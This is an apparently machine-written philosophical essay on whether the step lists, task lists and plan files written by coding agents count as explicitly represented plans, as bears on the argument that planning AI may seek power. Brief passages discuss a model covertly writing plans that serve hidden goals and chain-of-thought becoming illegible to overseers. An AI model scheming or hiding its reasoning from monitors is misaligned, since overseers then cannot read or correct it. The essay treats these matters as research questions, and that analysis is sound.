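# Written plans in language-model agents: whether they are represented plans, and whose

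## What language-model agents write and what is being asked

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps using a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text. The model writes text, including requests to run commands or open files. Ordinary software carries out each request and returns the result to the model, which continues from there. Coding agents, which write and repair software, are the best documented kind. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish detailed accounts of how their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, work.

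Before it changes a program, a language-model agent may write out the steps it will take, tick them off as it goes, or save them to a file for another run to pick up. Whether this makes it a planning agent matters in AI safety, because one of the main arguments about losing control of AI applies to systems that plan. Such a system, in working out how to reach a goal, may find that gaining power would help. Some definitions of a planning agent require an explicitly represented plan, which means, roughly, a stored item whose content something can read off and use directly. It is unclear whether a list of steps in plain English qualifies, though it looks like the easiest case. The list might be a record for the user, a note that has no effect on what the model does next, or a report of planning that happened elsewhere. The surrounding software often stores the list, so it is also unclear whether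 the plan belongs to the model alone or to the model and the software together.

### How an agent runs

A language model writes by repeating a forward pass, one run of the network that takes the text so far and produces the next token (a word or piece of a word). The new token is added to the text, and the network runs again. All the text the model receives at a forward pass, including what it has written, is its context. A hundred-word plan therefore takes at least a hundred forward passes, each of which has the plan's earlier words in its input.

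This happens inside a loop, which the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin describes for Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). The software first assembles a prompt from instructions, tool definitions, a description of the working folder and the user's message. The model then produces either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If it produces a tool call, Codex executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message for the user and makes no further tool call. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

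Codex sends the whole conversation again with every query. Unless the tools or the model change partway through, it usually only adds to the end, so the new prompt begins with the exact text of the old one. OpenAI's servers save time and money by reusing the computation they have already done on that text, but the model could recompute all of it from the text alone. The context therefore carries the task from one tool call to the next. The context has a maximum length, and Bolin explains that when a conversation passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it, a process engineers call compaction.

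The scaffold, which many engineers call the "harness", is the software that feeds the model text, runs its tool calls and stores its files. Anthropic writes, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The scaffolded system is the model, the scaffold and the stored text together.

### An agent repairs a date parser

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a date parser that reads "03/04/2026" as 4 March instead of 3 April. The agent lists four steps: find the parser, reproduce the failure, change the code, and rerun the tests. It finds the parser and writes a test that reproduces the failure, but then loses its context. A new run opens the file where the first run saved the list and resumes at step three.

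Real agents work in much this way. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a sequence that Claude might follow when asked to fix failing tests: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Anthropic says each result informs the next step, and nothing in the description requires the agent to write the sequence down beforehand. An agent could go through all four steps of the date-parser repair without a written list, and its tool calls would occur in the same order.

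If an agent writes a list of steps, the list can be in the model's reasoning text, in a task list that the scaffold keeps, or in a memory file. Text in any of these places is a written plan if it sets out what to do, in what order and for what goal. How long the plan lasts and which parts of it are lost depend on where it is stored.

### Reasoning text

Reasoning text, also called chain of thought, is what a model writes before it answers or acts. *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, describes Claude restating the problem, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning paths that fail. Claude can also write reasoning between tool calls, after seeing each result. The four steps of the date-parser repair might first appear in this text, perhaps next to a rejected alternative such as replacing the parser with a standard library.

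The text affects later forward passes only while it stays in the context. During a chain of tool calls, developers have to send Claude's reasoning back unchanged with each tool result, because the model is still in the middle of one response. Once the user sends a new message, whether earlier reasoning stays in the context depends on the model. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and their successors among the models that keep reasoning from all earlier turns. For older models, and for Claude Haiku 4.5, the interface removes it. If the user of such a model interrupted with a question after step two, the four steps would disappear from the context unless the model had also written them somewhere else. Switching models can have the same effect, since each model can read the reasoning of only certain others. For example, moving a conversation from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus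 5.5 drops Fable 5.1's reasoning from earlier turns.

The plan that a user reads in a commercial agent's "thinking" display is usually not the text that the model works from. No setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. Developers receive either a summary written by a different model or an empty field. In both cases they also receive an encrypted copy of the full text, which Anthropic's server decrypts when they send it back. Codex handles reasoning similarly, attaching a readable summary to encrypted content.

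Some recent Claude models also write brief progress updates between tool calls, describing what they have just found and what they are about to do. Anthropic describes these updates as written for the person watching the agent rather than as reasoning. But when the developer returns the block containing an update, the model receives the full note again as part of the input from which it produces its next action.

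Compaction removes reasoning text along with everything else in the old conversation. Claude Code replaces the conversation with a written summary, which keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early on. Codex receives a shorter list that includes an encrypted item, which Bolin writes "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". Because the item is encrypted, nobody outside OpenAI can read it to check whether it contains the four steps.

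### Task lists

A task list is a list of steps and their statuses that the scaffold stores and can show to the model again. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the model uses one tool call to create an item and another to change its status from pending to in progress to completed. It can also delete items that are no longer needed, and it can make a further call to bring the whole list back into the context. Once the date-parser agent has reproduced the failure, two of its four items are completed and the third is pending.

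Codex has a tool named "update_plan" for the same purpose. It takes a list of steps, each with a status, and allows at most one step in progress at a time. The scaffold does very little with the list. In a 2025 copy of the Codex source code on docs.rs, a software documentation site, a programmer wrote in a comment above the function that it "doesn't do anything useful", but that the tool gives the model a structured way to record its plan, which other programs can read and display. So no code in Codex executes step three of this list. The agent changes the parser only if the model later produces a tool call that does so.

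Other tools treat the list similarly. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for communication between agents and code editors, defines a plan as a description of how the agent intends to carry out a task. Under the protocol, agents should report the plan to the editor and update it as they work. The coding agent Kiro saves each list as a file, and a command loads it into a later session so that the agent can continue where it stopped.

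Both of the larger products have recently made the list optional. According to its documentation of late 2026, Anthropic provides the task-list tools by default only for Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, because newer ones "track multi-step work without a written todo list". In a personal blog post, *The update_plan Tool Goes Opt-In*, Vaughan (2026) reports that a change of 31 August 2026 made the Codex tool optional too. Vaughan has in mind teams that already keep their plans in another system, such as an issue tracker, where a second list gets in the way. Anthropic's reason is instead about what the models can do, but it gives no measurements to support this and doesn't say where the newer models keep track of the steps. They might do it in their reasoning text or in their activations (the network's internal numerical states), or they might work out the next step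 afresh each time from the record of what they have done.

### Memory files

A memory file is text saved outside the context so that a later run can read it. Every Claude Code session starts with a fresh context, and Anthropic describes two kinds of file that carry information between sessions. Users write CLAUDE.md files to give standing instructions, and Claude writes its own notes, which can cover ongoing work, deadlines and decisions. At the start of each session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines of the index to these notes, or the first 25 kilobytes if that is less. The detailed notes enter the context only if the model opens them.

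Anthropic says Claude treats these memory files as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee that the model will follow them strictly. A developer who needs something to happen at a fixed point, such as before every commit, can write a hook instead, a command that the scaffold runs whatever the model decides. The same step can be worded identically in a memory file and in a hook, but only the hook makes it happen without the model.

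Files also help within a session. After compaction, Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk. Anthropic says it also reloads up to five files that the agent has read or edited, starting with the most recently modified. A file of more than 5,000 tokens comes back only as a path, so the model would have to open a long plan to see its content. A short plan file that the agent has just updated would probably be reloaded in full.

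OpenAI recommends plan files for long jobs and calls them "living documents" in *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving*. The company reports that a file very similar to its published template enabled Codex to work for more than seven hours from a single prompt. The user can also check the approach in the plan before the work begins. In the template, OpenAI tells whoever writes a plan to treat its reader as a complete beginner who has only the current state of the code and this one file, with no memory of earlier plans, and a new run does start with little more than that.

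This is the position of the second run in the date-parser case. Had the user reopened the old session, Claude Code would have restored the saved conversation, which holds far more than a plan file does. The new run receives the words in the file but not the activations from which the first run produced them. It also lacks the first run's reasoning and the explanations that run tried and rejected, except where the first run wrote these down. If the file holds four lines and two ticks, the new run has to discover again that the parser swaps the day and the month. It does have the same network, with its general knowledge of how date parsers go wrong, and the failing test, still in the folder. The second run would have received exactly the same text if the user or a different company's model had written the four lines.

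### What Carlsmith asks of a planner

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls a system an agentic planner if it makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives and on the basis of models of the world. His standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. On his account, such a system has a model of how its actions cause outcomes, and uses it to select actions whose outcomes rate highly by its criteria. He wants the definition to pick out the systems to which the argument about power applies, since only a system that thinks in this way could use the discovery that power would help it achieve its objectives.

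Carlsmith does not require a particular algorithm or form of representation. A system qualifies if what it does is "close enough" to those two parts to justify predicting its behaviour as though it did them. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan moves, qualifies, while a thermostat does not. He leaves open the case of AlphaStar, which carries out long and flexible strategies in the video game Starcraft, because he cannot tell how far it represents the long-term consequences of its moves. He also allows that many interacting parts, none of them a planner, might together make up a planner. By this standard, the date-parser agent does not need its list to qualify. If we can predict that it will look for the tests in another folder when the first is empty, because it needs them for the repair, that counts towards its qualifying, even if it has written nothing.

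The list is not sufficient either. Carlsmith excludes a system that generates plans, but not in order to select actions that promote its objectives. His example is a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text generator, that continues a prompt announcing an excellent business plan. The model writes the plan, and nothing it does afterwards depends on it. He grants that such a model might be doing something like planning while it generates the text, but adds that we can't necessarily tell directly from the output. An agent is harder to classify, because its plan goes back into the context and tool calls follow. Those calls may depend on the plan, or the model might have made them anyway.

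In a later essay, the second in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith defines agentic planning more specifically as the ability to search over plans for achieving outcomes, choose between them by some criteria, and execute the chosen plan. Two of his further conditions for the dangerous cases bear on written plans. First, this kind of planning has to drive the behaviour in the case at hand. He notes that a system can have the ability without this being true, and that language models might be an example. Second, the system's later behaviour has to be coherent enough that it executes the plan rather than abandoning it for something else. He thinks existing AI agents already meet many of his conditions.

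The four lines about the date parser fit this later wording rather poorly. They contain one plan and no alternatives, so they show at most the result of a search. The agent may have compared several repairs in its reasoning text or in its activations, or it may never have compared any. If "search" is read as loosely as "close enough" in the earlier definition, the lack of written alternatives would not matter much. On a stricter reading, "search" means a process, and a finished list is poor evidence that the process took place.

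Three questions remain about the four lines in the file. Are they a represented plan, or only text that an observer can read as one? Do they cause the agent's actions, so that the second run would have deleted the failing test if step three had been "delete the failing test"? And whose plan are they, given that one run wrote them, another continued from them, and between the runs they were stored on disk while no model was running?

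## What makes a plan explicitly represented

AI researchers wrote programs that store and execute plans decades before language models existed, and these programs are the clearest cases of explicit representation. One of the first was STRIPS, which planned for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described it in 1971. Given a goal, a set of possible actions and a description of the current state, STRIPS looks for a sequence of actions that leads from that state to the goal. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false.

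Suppose the robot is in the hall with its gripper empty, a box is in the storeroom, and the goal is for the robot to be in the hall holding the box. Three steps are enough:

| Step | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go from hall to storeroom | Robot in hall | Robot in storeroom | Robot in hall |
| Pick up box in storeroom | Robot in storeroom; box in storeroom; gripper empty | Robot holding box | Box in storeroom; gripper empty |
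| Go from storeroom to hall | Robot in storeroom | Robot in hall | Robot in storeroom |

STRIPS finds these steps by working back from the parts of the goal that are not yet true. The robot is already in the hall, so only "robot holding box" has to become true, and only picking up the box does that. The robot has to be in the storeroom to pick up the box, so it has to go there first. But going there makes "robot in hall" false, so a third step has to bring the robot back.

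The result is a list in the computer's memory. On the Stanford robot, a companion program called PLANEX executed these lists. It compared the plan with what the robot had recorded about its surroundings, and could repeat a step that had failed or skip one that was no longer needed.

Belief-desire-intention programs also store plans, but a programmer usually writes them in advance, in a library that records the goal each plan serves and the circumstances it suits. When the program acquires a goal, its interpreter picks a suitable plan, adds it to a separate list of current intentions, and executes it step by step.

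### Five tests

Five features of the robot's plan make it a clear case:

1. There is an identifiable stored item.
2. Its content gives the actions, their order and the goal.
3. That content is available without much further computation.
4. Something reads the plan and selects actions because of its content. This is the plan's consumer, here PLANEX.
5. The plan can be wrong, and an error in it produces a matching error in what the robot does.

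Each of the five features can serve as a test and has support in the literature. No author proposes all five together, so only the separate arguments for each feature support the combination.

One requirement for an explicitly represented plan is a stored item that carries its content. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, attributes the strictest version of this requirement to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. On their view, a distinct physical unit has to encode the content through its syntax, roughly the form and arrangement of its parts. Steiner thinks this is unrealistic for brains, where the same neurons take part in many representations. He requires only a distinct structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying that content at that time. Two such structures can share some parts but not all. This still excludes whatever a neural network stores in its connection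 weights, because the same weights hold many contents at once. A language model's general competence at repairing software is therefore not an explicit plan, even if it reliably leads to repairs.

**Actions, order and goal.** A belief is not a plan just because someone could work out a plan from it. In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) imagines a program that diagnoses faulty appliances. It might store the rule "if the appliance doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in", or only the belief that an unplugged appliance won't start. The rule specifies the next action, but a program with only the belief has to infer it, so Cummins expects that program to be slower and to make different kinds of error than one with the rule.

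A plan with several steps also needs a format in which order affects meaning. Sentences have this property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes it as part of a combinatorial syntax and semantics, in which the meaning of a complex expression depends on its parts and how they are put together. "Pick up the box, then go to the hall" and "go to the hall, then pick up the box" use the same parts to describe different plans.

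The goal has to be mentioned separately because a complete list of actions can leave it out. Cummins describes directions to his house that use only left and right turns and counts of intersections and houses. They give every action in order, but nobody could work out where he lives without following them on the ground or on a detailed map. The four lines about the date parser have a similar gap. They include "change the code" but not how the changed code should read "03/04/2026", which is in the user's request.

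**Availability.** The starting state, the goal and the possible actions already determine which sequences would bring the robot back with the box. But this information is not yet a plan that PLANEX could execute, because finding the right sequence requires a search. If ten actions are possible at every step, there are a thousand three-step sequences and ten billion ten-step sequences.

According to Steiner, Kirsh (1990) holds in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* that explicitness depends on how quickly a system can get at information and use it, and that the standard is constant time, meaning that reading an item takes no longer as the material grows. Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, points out that even formulas of first-order logic fail this standard, since parsing them does not take constant time. He thinks the delay is unimportant, because once a system has extracted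 the information and used it, the information is explicit.

Steiner's main objection is that ease of access alone would make too much information explicit. Information that a system could easily retrieve but isn't using would count as much as information it is using now. The objection is weaker when there is a stored item as well as easy access to it, as there is here. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) also takes a middle position, keeping a structural requirement but treating explicitness as a matter of degree. On a graded view, a plan in plain English is highly explicit for a reader that handles English easily and barely explicit for a program that can only compare character strings.

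Dennett's 1982 definition, which Chandler quotes, requires both a stored item and a mechanism that reads it, called a consumer. William Ramsey argues in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that the mechanism must do more than respond to the item. If a state reliably follows one event and triggers the next, we can explain everything it does as a link in a causal chain, and calling it a representation adds nothing. According to Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), calling it a representation adds something if its content helps explain how the system succeeds or fails at its tasks.

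If the robot's engineers displayed the plan on a screen while PLANEX worked from a copy in memory, the two would have the same words in the same order. But only editing the copy in memory would change where the robot goes, because only that copy has PLANEX as its consumer.

Whether something is explicitly represented also depends on which system is the consumer. Cummins notes that an interpreter (the software that runs a program) may read a chess program's code from a disk. The code is then a representation to the interpreter, but the chess program executes its rules without reading them, so it can't reason about them. What counts as part of a language-model agent matters for the same reason.

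**Error.** The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that, on the representational theory of mind, a belief is false because the representation it involves is false. Similarly, a mistake in a plan should reappear in the action. If the plan is to fetch the box from the storeroom but the box is in the office, the robot will drive to the storeroom and close its gripper on nothing. A flat battery would also stop the robot from fetching the box, but that failure would be unrelated to the plan's content.

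The error test alone is weak evidence for or against explicit representation. If Cummins's directions are wrong and take a visitor to the bus depot, the visitor can fairly complain of having the wrong information about where Cummins lives, even though the directions never explicitly represented his address. A good executor also catches some mistakes. If a person hands the robot the box on its way to the storeroom, PLANEX can skip the rest of the trip there, and the outdated step will have no effect. The test is therefore most informative when the executor has no other way to find out that the plan is wrong.

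### Recipes and adopted plans

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) distinguishes two meanings of "having a plan". A person who knows a cookbook's explicit instructions for roasting lamb by heart has a plan for roasting it, in the sense of a recipe, but may have no intention of cooking. Having a plan to roast lamb means that the person is going to do it, unless something changes.

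For Bratman, adopting a plan affects more than the final action. It settles a question, so the person doesn't keep reopening it without a reason. It raises questions about means, such as when to buy the meat. It also rules out conflicting options, such as going out for dinner that evening.

Martha Pollack's "Plans as Complex Mental Attitudes" (1990) applies the distinction to programs that have to work out what a user is trying to do. In one of her examples, a user wants to stop a colleague from reading a mail file and asks how to change the file's permissions. The colleague is the system manager, to whom the permissions don't apply. The user's recipe won't work, but she still has a plan, because she believes she can carry out the step and that it will achieve her aim, and she intends to carry it out for that purpose. A program that looked only for valid recipes would have trouble recognising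 what she was doing, and could not tell her that her method won't work.

In a belief-desire-intention program, a plan in the library is a recipe. The program adopts the plan when its interpreter adds it to the list of current intentions, but the steps stay the same. Philosophers who believe in a language of thought explain attitudes similarly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that the same mental sentence can be the object of a belief or a desire, depending on the role it plays in the person's thinking. They sometimes say that the sentence is in a "belief box" or a "desire box".

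We can't tell from a plan's wording whether anyone has adopted it. In Carlsmith's example, a model that continues a prompt about an excellent business plan produces a recipe at most. To show that an agent has adopted the steps it wrote, we would need evidence that they affect what it does next, and probably that they have some of the other effects Bratman describes, such as leading the agent to turn down an action that would make a later step impossible.

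### Plans as programs and plans as resources

PLANEX had some freedom in how it used a plan, but the plan still determined which actions it would choose from. People often use plans more loosely. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman describes a canoeist who, before entering a set of rapids, may plan to keep left, pass between two rocks and then cut to the right. Once in the water, the canoeist responds to the current with whatever skills are available and may abandon the plan. The plan is still useful because it helps the canoeist start in a good position.

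Suchman concludes that plans are resources for action and do not determine its course. Philip Agre and David Chapman draw a similar contrast in "What Are Plans For?" (1990). They distinguish the plan-as-program view, in which using a plan means executing a procedure, from the plan-as-communication view, in which it is more like following instructions in ordinary language. On the second view, the user has to work out what each instruction means in the situation at hand. For example, someone told to "turn left at the church" has to recognise the church and, if there are two left turns, decide which one the speaker meant.

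A language-model agent can use both enforced and advisory plans. A plan is enforced if the scaffold's code carries out its steps, as with a hook, and advisory if the model may ignore it, as with a memory file.

The consumer test requires a plan's content to affect which actions the agent selects, but the plan doesn't have to settle every action, so an advisory plan can meet the test. Someone who packs for a holiday from a list, for example, is still using the list if they leave out the umbrella after seeing the forecast. Counting only programs as explicit plans seems too strict, since it would exclude advisory plans and also the plans that most people write for themselves.

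But a looser standard is harder to apply. Engineers can look up the condition that led PLANEX to skip or repeat a step on its list. When a canoeist departs from a plan, however, an observer may be unable to tell whether the plan influenced the first few strokes or the canoeist would have made them anyway. The same problem arises when a language model follows an advisory plan. One good way to address it is to change the plan and see whether the actions change too.

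### A chess program and its queen

It may be a mistake to require an explicit plan. In the 1970s Dennett reported a conversation with the designer of a chess program, who said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." In a passage that Cummins quotes, Dennett says the remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program had many levels of explicit representation, but nothing in any of them meant that it should get its queen out early.

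If the designer was right, a program can have a belief, and perhaps a plan, that it doesn't store. The agent that repairs the date parser without writing a list would be a similar case.

Cummins first sets aside a version of the chess case that he finds boring. The program's code might contain a rule to deploy the highest-rated piece in certain circumstances. If these circumstances tend to arise early, when the queen is the highest-rated piece, the running program will construct and store the goal of deploying the queen. The goal is then explicit, though nobody would find it by reading the code. Deciding what a system represents therefore requires looking at what it constructs while it runs.

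In the more interesting versions, the program never stores such a goal, and Cummins gives three ways in which it might bring out its queen all the same:

- The order of its operations might have this result. Suppose it considers low-rated pieces first and moves on to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move. If its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are hard to make early in the game with minor pieces, it will reach the queen too soon.
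- The opponents might cause it. The program's tactics for controlling the centre might be poor enough that good players can threaten its knights, leaving a queen move as the only defence. Cummins remarks that early deployment is then really the opponent's goal.
- The code might contain an instruction to deploy the queen early, which the program executes without having any representation of it to reason about.

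Cummins accepts that all three cases contain information about the queen, but he denies that the program believes anything about bringing it out early. He thinks a belief must at least exist in the system, be available as a premise in reasoning, and be open to assessment against evidence. Chandler prefers to say that the program tacitly wants its queen out, because producing that outcome is a function of its behaviour. This description fits a program whose designer intended the result, but not Cummins's first two versions, in which early queen moves are an accident of the design.

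Fodor replies to Dennett in *Psychosemantics* (1987) by distinguishing core cases from derivative ones. Chandler explains the distinction with Fodor's comparison to water. People called many liquids "water" before chemists found that H2O was responsible for the properties they cared about, such as quenching thirst. Samples of H2O are the core cases, and the other liquids are derivative. Similarly, Fodor thinks that explanations in terms of belief and desire work because, in the core cases, an internal state with the right content causes the behaviour. His slogan, as Steiner quotes it, is "No intentional causation without explicit representation". The queen example is not a core case, so the designer's remark uses "thinks" in a derivative sense at best.

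Fodor requires explicit representation for the particular thoughts that cause behaviour, which would include a plan that guides action. A system's rules can be built in instead, and some of them must be, because a system that needed an explicit rule for applying each explicit rule would never act.

In *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (1988), Dennett agrees that talk of beliefs and desires is indispensable in practice and predicts behaviour well. But he finds no argument in Fodor's book from this usefulness to the conclusion that beliefs are definite internal states. He is still willing to try this bold theory first, as biologists did when they treated genes as simple units of inheritance, and to retreat from it if the mechanisms turn out not to match.

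On Dennett's side of the dispute, a standard based on prediction, such as Carlsmith's "close enough" test for planners, does not require a stored plan. On Fodor's side, successful prediction is only evidence that a stored plan may be causing the behaviour, and if there is no such plan, describing the system as planning explains nothing. On either view, an opponent who predicts that a chess program will bring its queen out early can prepare to attack the queen.

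The mechanism matters when circumstances change. A program that brings its queen out early only because good opponents force it to will keep the queen at home against weak ones, whereas a program with a direct instruction will bring it out against everybody. A program that could learn and had stored "get the queen out early" as a belief could drop it after losing enough games, while a program that merely executed the instruction could not revise it in this way. The designer's remark predicts the same thing in each case until somebody tries one of these changes. A predictive standard is therefore safest in circumstances where people have already tested the predictions, and an argument about how future AI systems might seek power mostly concerns circumstances where they have not.

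### An explicit objective instead of an explicit plan

A well-known definition in AI safety, from *Risks from Learned Optimization* by Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019), calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective function. The definition requires the objective function, a rule for scoring these possibilities, to be "explicitly represented within the system", but does not require this of a plan.

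This definition of an optimizer gives different results from one that requires an explicit plan. A chess program that scores each legal move by a stored formula and plays the best one is an optimizer, even if it never stores a sequence of moves. A machine that runs through a fixed list of steps has an explicit plan but is not an optimizer, because it doesn't search. STRIPS fits both definitions if a goal that a sequence either reaches or misses counts as an objective function.

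A language-model agent usually has its objective in writing too, since its context contains the user's request, often in one sentence. The tests for a plan apply to that sentence with small changes. It is a stored item, and its meaning is readily available to a system that handles English. But the definition also requires the agent to compare possibilities and use the sentence to score them. An agent could produce the right repair from habit, having seen thousands of similar requests in training, without comparing possibilities at all.

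Richard Ngo, in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), calls this definition a promising start but doubts that "explicit representation" is clear enough to rely on. He asks what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. If it represents nothing explicitly, the definition would exclude people, our best examples of planners. He also objects that the definition doesn't distinguish goal-directed planners from local optimisers such as gradient descent, which trains neural networks by making many small adjustments.

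Ngo thinks Dennett's predictive approach works only when we already know which goals a system is likely to have, which we don't for a very large neural network. He instead wants a definition based on how the system thinks. His proposal has six dimensions, each a matter of degree. One is planning, which he describes as considering a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones. Another is coherence, or how unified the system is in carrying out the single plan it judges best. A system could score highly on both without storing a plan in a form an outsider could read.

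His question about brains is hard partly because, as Steiner observes, contents are not physically present in a brain the way they are on a sheet of paper. A plan file is much more like the sheet of paper. Anyone can open it, count the steps and check their order, so there is little doubt that it contains a stored item. Ngo's doubt still applies to the model that reads the file. Opening the file doesn't show whether the model chooses its next action because of step three or would have chosen the same action if the file were empty.

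## The case that a written plan is the agent's plan

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that a language agent's files can hold its plans in much the way that a person's mind does. They use "language agent" to mean a language model inside a larger program, which keeps the agent's beliefs, desires and plans as sentences and determines how the model processes them. Their claim is about the model and the program together. They say that a language model by itself can't form memories or execute long-term plans.

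### Sentences that the software consults

The main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled with 25 agents in 2023. Each agent starts with a written backstory that gives its occupation, relationships and goals. As the agent moves around the town, the program records its observations as sentences in a "memory stream". The stream soon gets long, so the language model scores the memories for importance and picks out the relevant ones. It also writes general conclusions, such as what the agent values. The model uses each day's important memories to write a plan for the next day. The plan goes into the same stream, and the model can revise it if something unexpected happens.

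One agent's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program passed this goal and a summary of recent events to the planning step. The agent then met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that without the goal, little connects these conversations.

For philosophers such as Dennett, who care only about how well beliefs and desires explain behaviour, that is nearly enough. Representationalists such as Fodor also require suitable internal states. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use three of his conditions. The states must have meanings that we can evaluate, for instance as true or false; they must have causal powers; and the generalisations of everyday psychology, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want, must be largely true of them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini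 conclude that the sentences in Smallville meet all three and that, for these agents, "their language of thought is English".

Their argument is about beliefs and desires, but it extends to plans fairly easily. The agent can carry out "Invite the neighbours in the morning" or fail to, even though the sentence isn't true or false. The sentence is in the memory stream, and we can predict from it where the agent will be in the morning.

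In a 2023 essay for the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim that the architecture enforces the roles of the stored beliefs and desires, and that we can learn an agent's plans by reading the sentences in its memory. They accept that nobody can read the network's computations this way. But nobody can read a person's plans from the connections between neurons either, and we still explain what people do by their plans.

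The program in Smallville stores the plan and makes it available to the model, but the model could still produce an action unrelated to it, so saying that the program "enforces" the plan seems too strong. The argument also needs the premise that a model given a plan will usually choose actions that fit it. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how models behave, and the program's design doesn't guarantee it.

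Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider a model that develops its own goals and writes a party plan that secretly serves them. They think this unlikely, partly because nobody tells the model that its output controls an agent. That is no longer true of coding agents such as Codex, whose prompts define the tools the model can call. Their other reason, which holds up better, is that the model's weights don't change while the agent runs, so it would have to write any long-term scheme into the agent's memory, where people could read it.

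### Inner speech for a larger system

In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner starts from an even lower opinion of the bare model. He describes language models as "agent smoothies", blended from the writing of many people with different perspectives and lacking lasting goals of their own. A chatbot may reply angrily to a user's insult, but the anger disappears once the insult is no longer in the prompt. He proposes making a language model one component of a larger system, where it would do what inner speech does for people.

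Buckner introduces the idea through two psychologists' disagreement about why young children talk to themselves. Jean Piaget thought this talk was a side effect of not yet understanding conversation. Lev Vygotsky thought it helped children solve problems and later became the silent inner speech of adults. A child learning to tie shoelaces, for example, may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears that keeps the movements in order. An agent's task list might likewise be a tool for solving problems or a by-product.

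Buckner takes Vygotsky's side. He draws on the philosopher Andy Clark, who lists six ways language helps a thinker, including by coordinating plans and reducing how much the thinker has to work out on the spot. Buckner thinks several AI systems already use text in these ways.

Inner Monologue is a robot system from Google. In a simulated task, a person asked it to move all the blocks into bowls of a different colour. The language model wrote which block should go in which bowl and then a first action, "pick up the yellow block and place it in the blue bowl". Other modules added text to the same prompt, describing the scene and reporting whether each action had worked. In another test, the researchers made a block too heavy to lift and gave the system a hint about the weight. The model proposed finding a lighter block.

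Another is Tree of Thoughts, in which the model writes several possible next steps, an evaluation module scores them, and a search algorithm explores the most promising. In the Game of 24, the player has to make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. Buckner reports that GPT-4 solved 7.3 per cent of the puzzles by itself and 74 per cent with this method. The four lines about the date parser don't show whether the agent did the searching that Carlsmith's later definition requires. With Tree of Thoughts we can tell, because the alternatives are written down and ordinary code can do the searching.

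Buckner treats inner speech as one strategy among several, not as a requirement for thinking. People who report little of it do worse on tests of rhyming and verbal memory, but they seem about as good at switching between tasks. An agent that repairs the parser without a list may likewise be using another strategy. Buckner also grants that words sometimes help a model for reasons unrelated to their meaning. In one experiment, models that learned to write rows of dots before answering solved problems that they otherwise failed. But the extra computation that such dots allow can't fully explain Inner Monologue, because the model learns that a block is too heavy only from the words in its prompt.

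### Why "rerun the tests" should keep its ordinary meaning

Both proposals assume that the model takes words in roughly their usual sense. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind give a reason to expect this. They want to measure how much reasoning a model can do between steps that people can read, so they need a standard for what is readable.

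A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, and it predicts better if it gives words the meanings those people gave them. In programmers' writing, for example, "I reran the tests" often comes just before a report that they passed or failed. When the model later writes its own reasoning, it uses the same vocabulary and a network that was first trained this way. It should therefore get about as much information from "Rerun the tests" as a programmer would.

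*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) claims that models, while predicting text, sometimes form rough and partial representations of what the text's author believes, wants and intends, and that these representations influence what the models write. If so, a model continuing from the four lines may represent someone who intends to rerun the tests, as well as what rerunning them involves.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the argument from training only when training has directly optimised the text to imitate human writing or to look good to human readers, and when other training pressures are weak. Reinforcement learning adds another pressure because it rewards a model for completing tasks whether or not its reasoning is in good English. They expect that in current models this pressure is much weaker than the original training, but think a large increase in it could make the reasoning harder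 to understand.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, are more permissive. They still count text as "natural-language-rooted" after any ordinary reinforcement learning, even if it becomes illegible in practice. But they exclude several changes to how a model uses its output:

- The model passes itself continuous numerical states, or new symbols that had no meaning in its original training.
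- It adds together the numerical codes of several words and reads the sum as its next input.
- Developers train the text to carry as much information as possible about the network's activations.
- Training adjusts the model by sending error signals back through the text as if it were another layer of the network.

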